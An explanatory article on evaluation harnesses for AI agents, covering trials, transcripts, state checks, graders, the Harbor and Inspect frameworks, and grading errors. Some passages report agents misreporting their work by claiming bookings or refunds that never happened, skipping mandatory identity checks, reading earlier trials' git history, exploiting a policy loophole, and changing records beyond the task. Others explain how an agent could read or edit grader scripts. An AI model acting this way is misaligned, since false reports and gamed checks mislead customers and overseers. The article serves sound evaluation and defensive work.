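# Evaluation harnesses for AI workflows: capability and regression evals, and how state checks, transcript rules and rubrics are combined

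## What an evaluation harness is

An evaluation harness is software that tests an AI system by giving it tasks, recording what it does, grading the results and adding up the grades. Engineers usually shorten "evaluation" to "eval". Most of the systems they test this way run on language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text.

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) traces the word "harness" from the straps that tie a draught horse to a cart to the "test harness" of software engineering. A test harness consists of the scripts and stand-in components that run code under controlled conditions so that an engineer can see how it behaves. Machine-learning researchers then borrowed the term for programs that give a model a standard set of questions and mark the answers. When models only answered questions, such a program could simply send each question and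 compare the reply with an answer key.

### Workflows and agents

That comparison is not enough when the model is one part of a larger system. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides such systems into workflows and agents. In a workflow, a programmer has fixed the order of the model calls in code, including any branches. For example, one call might sort a customer message into "refund", "technical problem" or "general question", and the code would then pass the message to another call with a prompt for that category.

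In an agent, the model chooses the steps. It calls a tool (a function such as a database lookup or a payment), reads the result and picks the next action. This loop repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit. The agent harness is the software around the model, meaning its prompt, its tools and the code that runs the loop.

People often confuse evaluation harnesses with agent harnesses. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent harness as what wraps a model so that it can act, and an evaluation harness as what wraps the whole agent so that someone can test it. De Macedo describes the same distinction as two loops. The agent harness runs the inner loop of actions and observations within a single task, while the evaluation harness runs the outer loop, which goes from task to task and collects scores.

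Comparing one answer with a key isn't enough to evaluate workflows or agents, partly because both take many steps. If a system needs ten steps, gets each one right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will finish the job correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Real agents recover from some mistakes, so this estimate is pessimistic, but errors still carry forward. A wrong final answer also gives little clue to which step failed.

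The other difficulty is that these systems change things. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) point out in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* that if a chatbot makes something up, the error stays in the text, where the user can ignore or correct it. A system with tools, however, can overwrite a customer's record or trigger a payment. A fixed workflow with access to the billing system can do that as easily as an agent can.

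*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) concludes that a tester should ask whether the system behaved correctly over time and within its constraints, and that a single correct output proves nothing. The second claim is a little strong, since one success does prove that success is possible, but a shop about to let an agent issue refunds needs to know much more than that.

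### A task and what it leaves behind

This invented example adapts a refund task outlined in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. An online shop uses an agent to answer support requests. An annoyed customer writes that an $80 lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent must verify the customer's identity, refund at most $100, close the support ticket and explain the decision clearly.

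That is a task, which is one test with a fixed input, a starting environment and criteria for success. (The definitions here largely follow the same guide, which Anthropic published in January 2026.) The input is the customer's message. The environment is a test copy of the shop's systems, containing the customer's record, the order for the lamp and an open ticket. The criteria are the four things the agent must do. A real customer would answer questions along the way, so a second language model often plays the customer.

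Each attempt at the task is a trial. Language models produce different outputs on different runs, so testers usually run the same task several times. The agent might verify the customer's identity in four trials and skip that step in the fifth.

A trial produces a transcript and a final state, and both can be graded. The transcript contains all the messages, tool calls and tool results, along with any reasoning the system recorded. The final state is the condition of the environment when the trial ends. In the refund task, it includes the ticket's status, the entries in the refunds table and the messages that were sent.

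Whoever writes the criteria has to anticipate what a good result looks like, and sometimes gets this wrong. Anthropic describes giving its model Claude Opus 4.5 a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service conversations. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better solution than the task's writers had in mind, but the trial counted as a failure.

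### When the transcript and the final state disagree

An agent can end a conversation with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database contains no reservation. Someone who read only the transcript might well mark the trial as passed. Anthropic uses this example to explain why the final state needs its own definition.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 recorded τ²-bench conversations from eight model families. The benchmark checks whether the environment ended in the state the task required, and 1,730 conversations failed that check. Advani sorted these failures by the agent's closing message. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, the agent claimed to have completed something it had not done. The figure was only 3% in telecom. This may be because the simulated customer could check the state independently, but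 Advani says that establishing the cause would require more environments of this kind.

These are shares of the failures. Of all the conversations, 616, or about 6%, contained false claims of success. The sorting was fairly rough because it relied on phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot", although human readers agreed with it on 91.5% of a sample of 200. The models, which include Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer the newest, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

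The opposite mismatch also occurs, where the agent reaches the correct final state but breaks a mandatory rule. Cao and colleagues call this "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026). Suppose the support agent refunds the $80, closes the ticket and writes a friendly message, but never verifies who the customer is. The database is correct, but an agent that skips this check can send money to strangers. According to Advani's summary, Cao and colleagues found procedural breaches in 27 to 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Language models did part of the judging, so the range deserves some caution.

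Cao and colleagues also describe a less noticeable problem, in which the database is correct but the agent has told the user something false. The agent might refund $80 and tell the customer to expect $100.

### Graders and suites

A grader is any logic that scores some aspect of a trial, and one task can have several. In the refund task, a state check (code that inspects the final state) would check that the ticket is closed and that the shop's records show a single refund of no more than $100. A transcript rule (code that inspects the recorded steps) would check that the agent verified the customer's identity before issuing the refund. A rubric (a list of criteria in plain language, which a language model usually applies) would cover whether the agent's message explains the decision clearly.

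The language model that applies the rubric is called a model grader. People can also grade trials, but they are slow and expensive, so teams often use them only to check the model grader.

A suite is a set of tasks that a team runs and reports together for one purpose. The shop might put refunds, cancellations and complaints that need a human manager into one customer-support suite. A capability eval measures what the system can do, and its score should start low enough to leave room for improvement. A regression eval checks whether the system still does what it used to do, and its score should stay close to 100%.

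None of this vocabulary is settled. In January 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" and asked the public which terms the field should standardise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of ten governments and their AI institutes, uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks, and notes that others call the same thing a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. Its rubrics differ slightly as well: they define a series of scoring levels, where the refund rubric lists criteria that a message either meets or fails to meet. A reader who moves between sources will run into these equivalents:

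| Term | Other names for roughly the same thing |
|---|---|
| Task | Problem, test case, test item, sample |
| Transcript | Trace, trajectory |
| Final state | Outcome |
| Model grader | LLM-as-a-judge, autograder |
| Suite | Evaluation, benchmark |
| Agent harness | Scaffold |

### Whose score it is

Published results usually attribute a score to a model alone, but the agent harness it runs in can change that score substantially. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised agent harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the highest and lowest scores of the six leading models in the standardised harness.

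Newer models show the same thing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four agent harnesses, and on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 the order of the two best-known models depended on the harness:

| Model | Solved in OpenHands | Solved in PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 of 63 | 19 of 63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 of 63 | 38 of 63 |

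Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck. Claude's 17-task drop between the two harnesses is much harder to explain by chance.

Some of the causes are mundane. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs across two of the study's benchmarks hung on a final command that never finished. OpenHands ends a run when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them with the model Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command with a required part missing. A tester who saw only the scores would have attributed all these failures to the models.

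A gap in scores between agent harnesses doesn't show that one is better in general. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that no harness led consistently on its set of hard tasks, and that the direction of the effect changed with the model. It also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so some gaps may come from how carefully someone connected the agent to the test.

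The size of the effect also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different agent harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks. Both estimates are uncertain, especially the lower one, whose 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.58.

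*Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends trying several agent harnesses when the question is about the model itself, and treating the harness as part of the system when the question is about a product. The shop is asking about a product, so it should test its support agent with the same prompt, tools and control loop it will use with customers. If it later rewrites the prompt, the old score describes a system it no longer runs.

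## How a harness runs trials and records them

An evaluation harness runs tests automatically, resets the test data each time and records what happened. Without one, the shop would have to test its support agent by typing the complaint about the lamp into a test account and watching the response. Someone would have to repeat this after every change to the prompt, each time putting the order, ticket and payment records back exactly as they were.

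Some teams write their own harness, and others start from an open-source framework such as Harbor or Inspect. Harbor comes from the team behind the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. The UK government's AI Security Institute develops Inspect with Meridian Labs.

### One trial from start to finish

A trial starts when the harness loads a task. Harbor's *Overview* describes a task as a folder that holds an instruction, a settings file, a definition of the environment, a reference solution and a test script. For the refund, the instruction would contain the customer's complaint, and the environment definition would describe the test copy of the shop's systems. The reference solution is a known correct way to do the task. If the test script gives it full marks, an agent can in principle pass the task.

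The harness then builds the environment from the recipe, usually in a container, a closed-off space that software can create and delete on demand, with its own files and programs. It starts the agent, connects its tools, delivers the customer's message and begins recording the transcript.

An agent that doesn't stop by itself runs until it reaches a limit, which may be on messages, tokens (the word fragments that models process), time or cost. In one example for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute limits each attempt to 10 minutes of working time, with a fallback limit of 30 minutes of elapsed time. Working time normally excludes time spent on model requests that the software had to repeat, so delays caused by a busy provider don't count towards the 10 minutes.

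Where to set the limit depends on what the test is meant to find out. In tests of hacking skills, the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical evaluations allow, and that they then solved some tasks for the first time. A tight limit would have made those tasks look impossible. The shop, however, wants to know what its agent does under the limit that real customers will meet, so it should test with that limit.

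After the agent stops, the harness saves the final state. According to Harbor's *Artifact Collection*, if grading will take place in a separate environment, Harbor copies the agent's files, shuts down the agent's container, and only then exports databases and copies the other services' logs. This order prevents any program the agent left running from interfering with the database exports and service logs.

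The graders run next, and the harness stores their scores in a folder with the agent's logs, the collected files and the configuration. When collection fails, Harbor lets the trial continue and notes the failure in a list of the collected files. Graders should check that list. Otherwise, a grader that finds no export of the refunds table could report that the agent issued no refund.

The harness has to separate the agent's failures from its own. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing*, Inspect passes expected errors back to the model, such as a command that times out or a file the agent has no permission to open, so the model can try something else. If the connection to the container breaks, Inspect ends the attempt and marks it as an error, without passing the error to the model.

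Harbor can retry trials that end in an error, but its *Configs* lists several errors that it doesn't retry by default, including agent timeouts and safety refusals by the model. This is sensible because those errors reflect the agent's behavior. If a harness reran a slow agent until it happened to finish in time, the results would overstate how well the agent performs for customers.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

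*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 300 agent tasks, divides each run into setup, execution and judging. The harness adds grading scripts, reference answers and checking tools to the agent's container only after the agent has stopped.

An agent that could read the test script for the refund task might create only the database entries the script checks for and skip the rest of the task. If it could edit the script, it wouldn't need to create even those entries. The agent could find the script by accident when it lists the files in its folder.

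Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* describes copying the tests into the container image as a common error under Terminal-Bench's original task format. Harbor's folder structure now prevents this. Since May 2026, Harbor (2026) has also been able to run the graders in a second container. Only files that the task's author has listed are transferred there from the agent's container.

Running the grader in a second container adds a security boundary and lets the grader have its own software, but the grader can then inspect only copied files, not running programs. If the task is to restart a web server, the task's author has to make sure the server's status is saved to a file before the agent's container shuts down.

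Some tests deliberately tell the agent that its answer was wrong and let it try again, so the grader affects the rest of the trial. In a hacking exercise in the UK AI Security Institute's guide to Inspect, for example, the agent must find a hidden piece of text and may submit up to three answers. This is reasonable for a puzzle, where a wrong guess does little harm. It would inflate the refund agent's score, because in live use nobody tells the agent that it has paid the wrong customer and lets it try again.

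### Three records of the same trial

Ye and colleagues grade each trial from the transcript, the logs of the services the agent called, and a snapshot of the environment taken afterwards. These records overlap a good deal, but each contains information the others lack.

The transcript shows what the agent read before it acted, what it wrote in its reasoning, and which of its attempted calls failed. In *Claw-Eval*, 3.3% of tool calls did not match the required format. A payment service would have no record of a refund request that failed this way before reaching it.

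However, the transcript is often not independent of the agent. Most agents in Harbor run inside the container, and Harbor typically builds the transcript from the log files they leave behind. If the agent's software repeats a payment request without logging it, the repeat will be missing from the transcript too. Ye and colleagues record the transcript outside the container, where the agent can't see it.

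The service logs show which requests arrived and their details. Suppose the agent writes a short script that asks the payment service for the $80 refund, and a mistake in the script sends the request three times. The payment log will show three requests for $80, while the transcript may show only the command "run the script".

Only the snapshot shows whether the payment service recognised the repeated requests and paid $80, or paid $240 instead. But the snapshot records only the final state, so it can't show that the agent skipped an identity check, or that it opened a stranger's order history by mistake and closed it again.

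A shop that can keep only one record besides the transcript should probably start with the snapshot, because it cares most about money and tickets. The service logs become more valuable as agents write and run more of their own code, because the transcript then shows less of what each command did.

### A clean start for every trial

Each trial should start from a fresh copy of the environment. Anthropic found in some internal evals that Claude was gaining an unfair advantage by reading the git history from earlier trials. Git stores old versions of files, so if the history isn't cleared between trials, a model can use it to see how the previous trial went.

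The refund task would go wrong in a simpler way if the harness didn't reset the database between trials. Suppose the agent refunds the lamp in the first trial. The second trial would then start with the ticket closed and one $80 payment already in the refunds table. An agent that did nothing would pass the state check, and an agent that issued the refund would fail because the table would contain two refunds.

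Trials that share an environment can also fail together, for example when five trials run out of memory on the same overloaded machine. Anthropic warns that such failures aren't independent, which makes the results unreliable as a measure of the agent.

Inspect gives each test its own container, even when a whole set of tests shares one container configuration. A new container doesn't reset anything outside it, though. For example, Ye and colleagues run their mock email and customer-record services outside the container, so they have to reset those services' logs between runs.

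Agents can also find answers on the internet. Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public. The container settings that Inspect generates automatically block network access. A team that supplies its own settings replaces these entirely, so its containers will normally have outbound internet access unless the team turns it off.

### Simulated customers

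The model that plays the customer has to answer the agent's questions, such as requests for an order number or postcode. A fixed script would stop making sense as soon as the agent asked something unexpected.

Harbor's *Simulate a user* describes a setup in which only the simulated user receives the task instruction, so the agent under test has to find out what the user wants by talking to them. The harness runs its graders after the conversation ends. The shop could give its simulated customer a short description of a person, the facts that person knows, and instructions to reveal some of those facts only when asked.

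AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends simulated users partly because they vary their wording and the course of the conversation from run to run, which exposes cases that a handwritten script would miss. Ye and colleagues raised the randomness setting of their simulated user to get more varied behaviour.

This variation adds to the agent's own. One customer gives the order number in the first message, and the next complains for six messages before mentioning it. If the agent passes the first trial and fails the second, the shop can't tell from the scores whether the agent was inconsistent or the second customer was harder to help.

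The simulated customer can also cause a trial to fail. If it makes up a postcode, the agent is right to refuse the refund, but the state check will find no refund and fail the trial. The final state would look the same if the agent had given up too early, so someone has to read the transcript to tell which happened. Changing the customer's model or description has a similar effect to changing the task, so the shop should treat it as a task change.

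### How the machine changes the score

The computer that runs the test can change the score, even when trials are isolated and the agent stays the same. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026). Anthropic's engineers noticed that their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

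Each task in the benchmark comes with a recommended amount of processor power and memory. The software that runs containers can guarantee each container a certain amount, and can also kill any container that exceeds a set limit. Anthropic had used the recommended amount as both the guarantee and the limit, which left no room for a brief spike in memory use. The leaderboard's containers ran with a different provider that let them exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

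The engineers then ran the benchmark under six settings, from the strict one (1x) to no ceiling, using the same Claude model, agent harness and tasks each time.

| Resources allowed | Trials lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No ceiling | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Between 1x and 3x, errors fell (p < 0.001), but the score did not clearly change (p = 0.40). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the setting had no effect. Anthropic found that most trials that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway.

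Above 3x, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every trial that no longer hit an error had passed, those trials would account for less than half of that rise. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that only work with a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites. It reports a p-value below 0.01 for the full 6-point rise but none for the rise above 3x, so 3x is a rough boundary.

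One task is to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory.

The ceiling partly determines what the benchmark measures, because a low ceiling favors economical agents and a high one favors agents that can exploit a powerful machine. Both abilities are worth testing, but readers can't tell which one a score reflects unless the tester reports the ceiling.

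The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software. Anthropic varied the memory across 227 problems with 10 attempts at each, and the score was only 1.54 points higher at 5x than at 1x, as expected for tasks that need less memory. Other Claude models showed an effect in the same direction on Terminal-Bench, though its size varied, and Anthropic had not rigorously tested models from other companies. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but they didn't measure this.

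Anthropic advises benchmark makers to give each task a guaranteed resource allocation and a higher limit at which the software kills the container. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes in use but narrow enough that scores at the allocation and at the limit differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the allocation met this standard. Anthropic also suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their settings.

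Harbor only partly supports this advice. Its *Managing Resources* lists separate policies for reserving memory and for capping it, but a task declares a single memory figure. The "guarantee" policy uses that figure as both the reservation and the cap, the same arrangement that caused Anthropic's crashes.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed Anthropic's method of choosing resource settings by first running the tasks with a lot of headroom. It also gave every task the same eight-hour limit. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or outputs that exceed the model's maximum length. Claude Sonnet 5 still occasionally timed out. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

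A support agent issuing a refund could easily run out of time if dozens of trials share one slow test copy of the payment service, though it is unlikely to run out of memory. The shop can check for this by rerunning the suite with fewer trials at once. If the score rises, some of the failures came from the test setup.

### What to version

To compare this month's score with last month's, the shop has to know everything that changed in between. It therefore has to record the resource limits and the versions of the model, the agent's prompt and tools, the tasks, the environment, the simulated customer and the graders.

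The same name can refer to different things over time, so names alone aren't enough. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of a standard Python container image, whose publisher can release an update under the same label. It advises specifying the image by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents, and changing the digest deliberately to get an update.

Not every change makes old results useless. With version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted a numbering scheme that tells users what to do with the trials they already have:

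| Number that goes up | What changed | What to do with old trials |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | Anything the agent meets: new tasks, corrected prompts, data, tools, resources | Rerun |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The graders: an overly strict test, a loophole, an adjusted model grader | Regrade |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation, an unreliable reference solution, software versions that are now fixed in place | Reuse |

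This is why the release was numbered 4.0 rather than 3.1, even though most tasks carried over. The team had changed the resources, removed eight tasks, and repaired the instructions, environments or graders of 19 others.

The shop has to rerun its trials if it rewrites the refund policy that the agent looks up during the task, but it only has to regrade them if it discovers that the state check rejects refunds of exactly $100. Old trials remain valid if the shop pins the software versions they used. Pinning newer versions changes the agent's environment, so the trials have to be rerun.

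Regrading takes little compute because the agent doesn't run again. According to Harbor's *Regrade*, Harbor copies the recorded outputs into a new trial, builds the new grading environment and writes a new result, leaving the original untouched. *Regrade* calls the feature "predictive" because the new result estimates what the trial would have scored under the new grader. The estimate should be good as long as the grader didn't influence the agent. It is unreliable for tests like the three-answer hacking exercise, where a different verdict on the first answer would have changed the rest of the trial.

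Harbor also won't regrade a trial if the new grader needs a file that nobody collected, so the shop should save more files than its current graders need. If it throws away the payment logs from its March trials, it can't grade those trials with a rule it writes in April about repeated refund requests.

### How Harbor and Inspect divide the work

Both frameworks separate the test, the agent, the environment and the grader, so that a team can replace one without rewriting the others. They use different terms, and the most confusing is "task", which in Inspect means a set of tests, an agent and a grader together.

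| Part | Harbor | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| A single test | Task | Sample |
| A set of tests | Dataset | Dataset |
| The agent | Agent | Solver |
| The environment | Container environment | Sandbox |
| The grader | Verifier | Scorer |

The larger difference is where the code runs. The UK AI Security Institute designed Inspect to run outside the container and send the model's commands into it. The agent's control loop and the grading code normally run outside too. In Harbor, most agents run inside the container as complete programs. This makes it easy to test a product such as Claude Code in the form people use, though Inspect can run such products as well.

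Inspect's graders can run commands in the agent's container, so they can check whether a program is still running. A Harbor grader that runs in its own container can't do this, but anything the agent left behind is less likely to mislead it. In the refund task, everything of interest ends up in a database or a log, so the shop loses very little by using Harbor's separate container.

Inspect can also grade a stored log again. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow*, it keeps the old scores next to the new ones by default. This makes it easy to see which verdicts a new grader has changed.

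Neither framework comes with a copy of the shop's payment system or refund policy. Anthropic recommends choosing a framework quickly and putting the effort into the tasks and graders.

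## Checking the final state with code

Most of what the shop cares about ends up in a database, so its first grader should probably be a state check. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict for the same state. When the verdict is wrong, an engineer can trace it to a line of code. Anthropic recommends such graders wherever possible. But the code applies exactly the conditions someone wrote, which may be stricter or looser than the task requires.

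### Matching an answer

The simplest check compares the agent's answer with a known correct one. Suppose a customer asks for the lamp's order number, which is L-1042. An exact match accepts "L-1042" and rejects "Your order number is L-1042". A tolerant match could ignore capitals and spaces, or look for the number anywhere in the reply. For quantities, it could accept any value within a set margin of the correct one.

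*TimeWarp* (2026), a web-browsing benchmark, grades with five functions: exact match, required text, forbidden text, number match and list match. They cover 229 of its 231 goals, and on a set of recorded runs their results matched a model grader's 99.87% of the time.

Looser matching introduces new errors. A search for "L-1042" anywhere in the reply also accepts "It isn't L-1042" and a reply that lists every order the customer has placed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) warns about both problems in a checklist for people who build agent tests. Many tasks are open to these errors. In WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of shops, forums and other websites, 176 tasks look for required text and only 45 need an exact match, according to *Surfer 2* (2025).

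### Running tests on code

A coding agent produces a program, so the check can run it. SWE-bench Verified gives agents bug reports from popular Python projects and checks each fix with two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code because they exercise the bug, and they must pass after the agent's fix. The pass-to-pass tests already pass on the original code and must keep passing, so a fix that breaks something else doesn't count.

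Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug that refunds the full price of discounted lamps. A fail-to-pass test would refund a discounted lamp and compare the amount with what the customer paid. Pass-to-pass tests would cover full-price refunds and cancellations. Running both groups before the agent starts would reveal any fail-to-pass test that already passes and so can't show that the agent fixed anything.

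### Inspecting files, settings and records

Other checks inspect whatever the agent was supposed to change. For tasks that alter data, WebArena checks the website's records, so an order counts only if it exists there, regardless of what the confirmation page showed. OSWorld, which gives agents a full desktop computer, runs a script after each task that can open files, read an application's settings, query a database or examine the elements on the screen.

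*OfficePrism* (2026) describes an error that existed only in the type of a stored field, while everything the user could see looked correct. If the refund agent saved the amount as the text "80" instead of the number 80, the record would look right on the screen, but the accounting software might leave it out of the day's total. A check that converts everything to text before comparing would miss the error.

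### Comparing databases

Each customer-service task in τ-bench comes with a list of correct actions. The harness applies these to a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the agent's final database. The agent can look things up in any order, as long as the two databases match. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for 507 business cases, including returns and refunds. Its check reports which fields differ, and it catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated records.

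A single expected database is awkward when several outcomes are acceptable. *Agent-Diff* (2026) instead compares the database before and after the trial, and the task's author describes the additions, deletions and updates that should appear. Any other change fails the task, with no partial credit. The shop's check can follow this pattern:

```python
def refund_check(before, after):
    changes = diff(before, after, ignore=["messages", "access_log", "updated_at"])

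    refunds = changes.take(table="refunds", kind="added",   order="L-1042")
    tickets = changes.take(table="tickets", kind="updated", id="T-77")

    return (
        len(refunds) == 1 and 0 < refunds[0].amount <= 100
        and len(tickets) == 1 and tickets[0].changed == {"status": "closed"}
        and len(changes) == 0      # nothing else in the database changed
    )
```

The `diff` function lists every row that differs between the two copies of the database. The next two lines remove the expected changes from that list: new refunds for the lamp's order and updates to the customer's ticket. The check passes if there was exactly one refund of an allowed amount, the only change to the ticket was its status becoming "closed", and the list is now empty.

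Without the last condition, the check would miss most accidental damage. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) examined 20 runs of one task in which agents had changed things they shouldn't have. The benchmark's own check reported success in 18 of them because it read the status field named in the goal, and the agents had instead edited descriptions, notes and plans.

A strict "nothing else" rule forces the task's author to decide what the agent was allowed to do. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the questions: which object the agent may edit, which fields may change, whether it may notify anyone, and whether a related object in another tool is part of the request. The refund check ignores unavoidable changes, such as timestamps and log entries, but a check can miss damage in any data it ignores. The refund check also skips the messages table, so it would pass an agent that issued the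 refund and also sent the customer's details to a stranger. The shop could add a line requiring every new message to go to this customer.

Some damage doesn't show up in a database's rows, so *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) also compares permissions, settings and data retention rules.

### Starting data and regrading

The refund check can refer to order L-1042 and ticket T-77 because the harness loads the same data before every trial, which engineers call seeding. The test system's clock must also be set to the same date each time, or a lamp bought "ten days ago" will eventually fall outside the refund period.

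Seeding also helps with regrading. The comparison uses the database from before and after the trial, but the harness only has to save the final version because it can rebuild the initial one from the seed at any time. Terminal-Bench has saved each trial's output files, including database snapshots, since version 3.0.

Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *AgentMercury*, generate whole simulated businesses with seeded data, attach rules to them, and test those rules with database queries after the agent stops. A rule might require an event in one system to have a matching record in another, where the software doesn't create that record by itself. In the shop, the rule could require an accounting entry for every refund.

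### When a check rejects good work

False fails often happen because the check requires something the task never stated. An audit of Terminal-Bench found tasks that told the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. Anthropic also describes several tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. These tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only scores above it. Models such as Claude, which followed the instruction, were marked lower than models that ignored the stated goal.

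Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific papers, and later scored 95%. Anthropic attributes the rise to fixing faults in the grading and the tasks, and to a less restrictive agent harness. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's developers, about two-thirds of the rise came from switching the harness to Claude Code, which took the score from 42% to 78%. Correcting the grading and tasks then took it to 95%.

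The grading fault came from how the developers set the range of accepted answers. They had run each paper's code three times and calculated the range from the spread of the three results. When all three runs gave the same number, the spread was zero, and the check rejected answers that differed only by rounding. In an example from Anthropic, the expected answer was 96.124991… and the agent answered 96.12. Other tasks were so vague that answers based on a reasonable reading were marked wrong. The developers checked the answers to eight tasks by hand and marked them correct, and removed a ninth task because its data was no longer online.

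These faults had gone unnoticed because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new. Few agents got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

The τ²-bench flight booking mentioned earlier is harder to classify. A distressed customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids, so the correct outcome under the check is a refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model instead upgraded the ticket and then moved the flight, because the policy allowed any passenger to change cabin and allowed passengers in higher cabins to change flights. In other conversations, it cancelled the booking and made a new one.

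The announcement calls the upgrade route legitimate, but Anthropic's system card, the technical report on the same model, says that such workarounds conflicted with the apparent intent of the policy. An airline might well agree with the system card. The real fault was that the policy text left the question open, and the behaviour stopped when Anthropic's testers wrote that no route to a modification was allowed.

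Anthropic also corrected setup and grading faults in the airline tasks, including the loopholes. The original tasks had made Claude Opus 4.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 look equally good, with scores of 70.1% and 70%. On the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%.

### How often checks reject good work

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) asked six experts to judge 1,302 recorded runs by web agents and compared their verdicts with those of each benchmark's own checks. When a check passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. But the checks passed only 55.9% of the runs the experts considered successful. In one of these runs, the user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent replied that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park, and failed because the check accepted only the words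 "Acadia National Park".

The strictness didn't affect every model equally. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than GPT-4o under the checks (29.5% to 25.6%) but lower in the experts' judgment (33.3% to 42.3%).

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. It found that 10.7% were false fails and another 4.7% came from broken tasks, such as a question about battery level on a virtual machine with no battery. These rates can't be compared directly with the 2025 result, because they are shares of recorded failures, while the 2025 result is a share of the runs that really succeeded. If 30 of 100 runs really succeeded, checks with the error rates Lù and colleagues found would pass about 17 of them and wrongly fail 13. The checks would record about 80 failures in all, so roughly 16% of the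 recorded failures would be wrong. The studies also share data, since 93 of the 150 runs came from the AgentRewardBench collection.

Both studies found the fewest errors in WorkArena, whose checks read records in an office software system. Dong and colleagues found no false fails among its 24 runs. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) breaks down the AgentRewardBench figures and shows that WorkArena's checks recognised 91.9% of successful runs, compared with 53.8% for WebArena's. However, record checks recognised only 38.5% of successful runs on WorkArena++, which sets longer tasks in the same software.

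Checks also go out of date. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of OSWorld's 46 tasks for the Chrome browser had broken because the live websites they relied on had changed. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points. WebArena now has a repaired release, WebArena-Verified. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) says it has audited tasks and reference answers, as well as deterministic checks.

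### When a check passes bad work

A false pass happens when the check tests too little. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the check confirms that the database is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that returns nothing passes all of these tasks, which gave it a score of 38%, higher than that of an agent based on GPT-4o.

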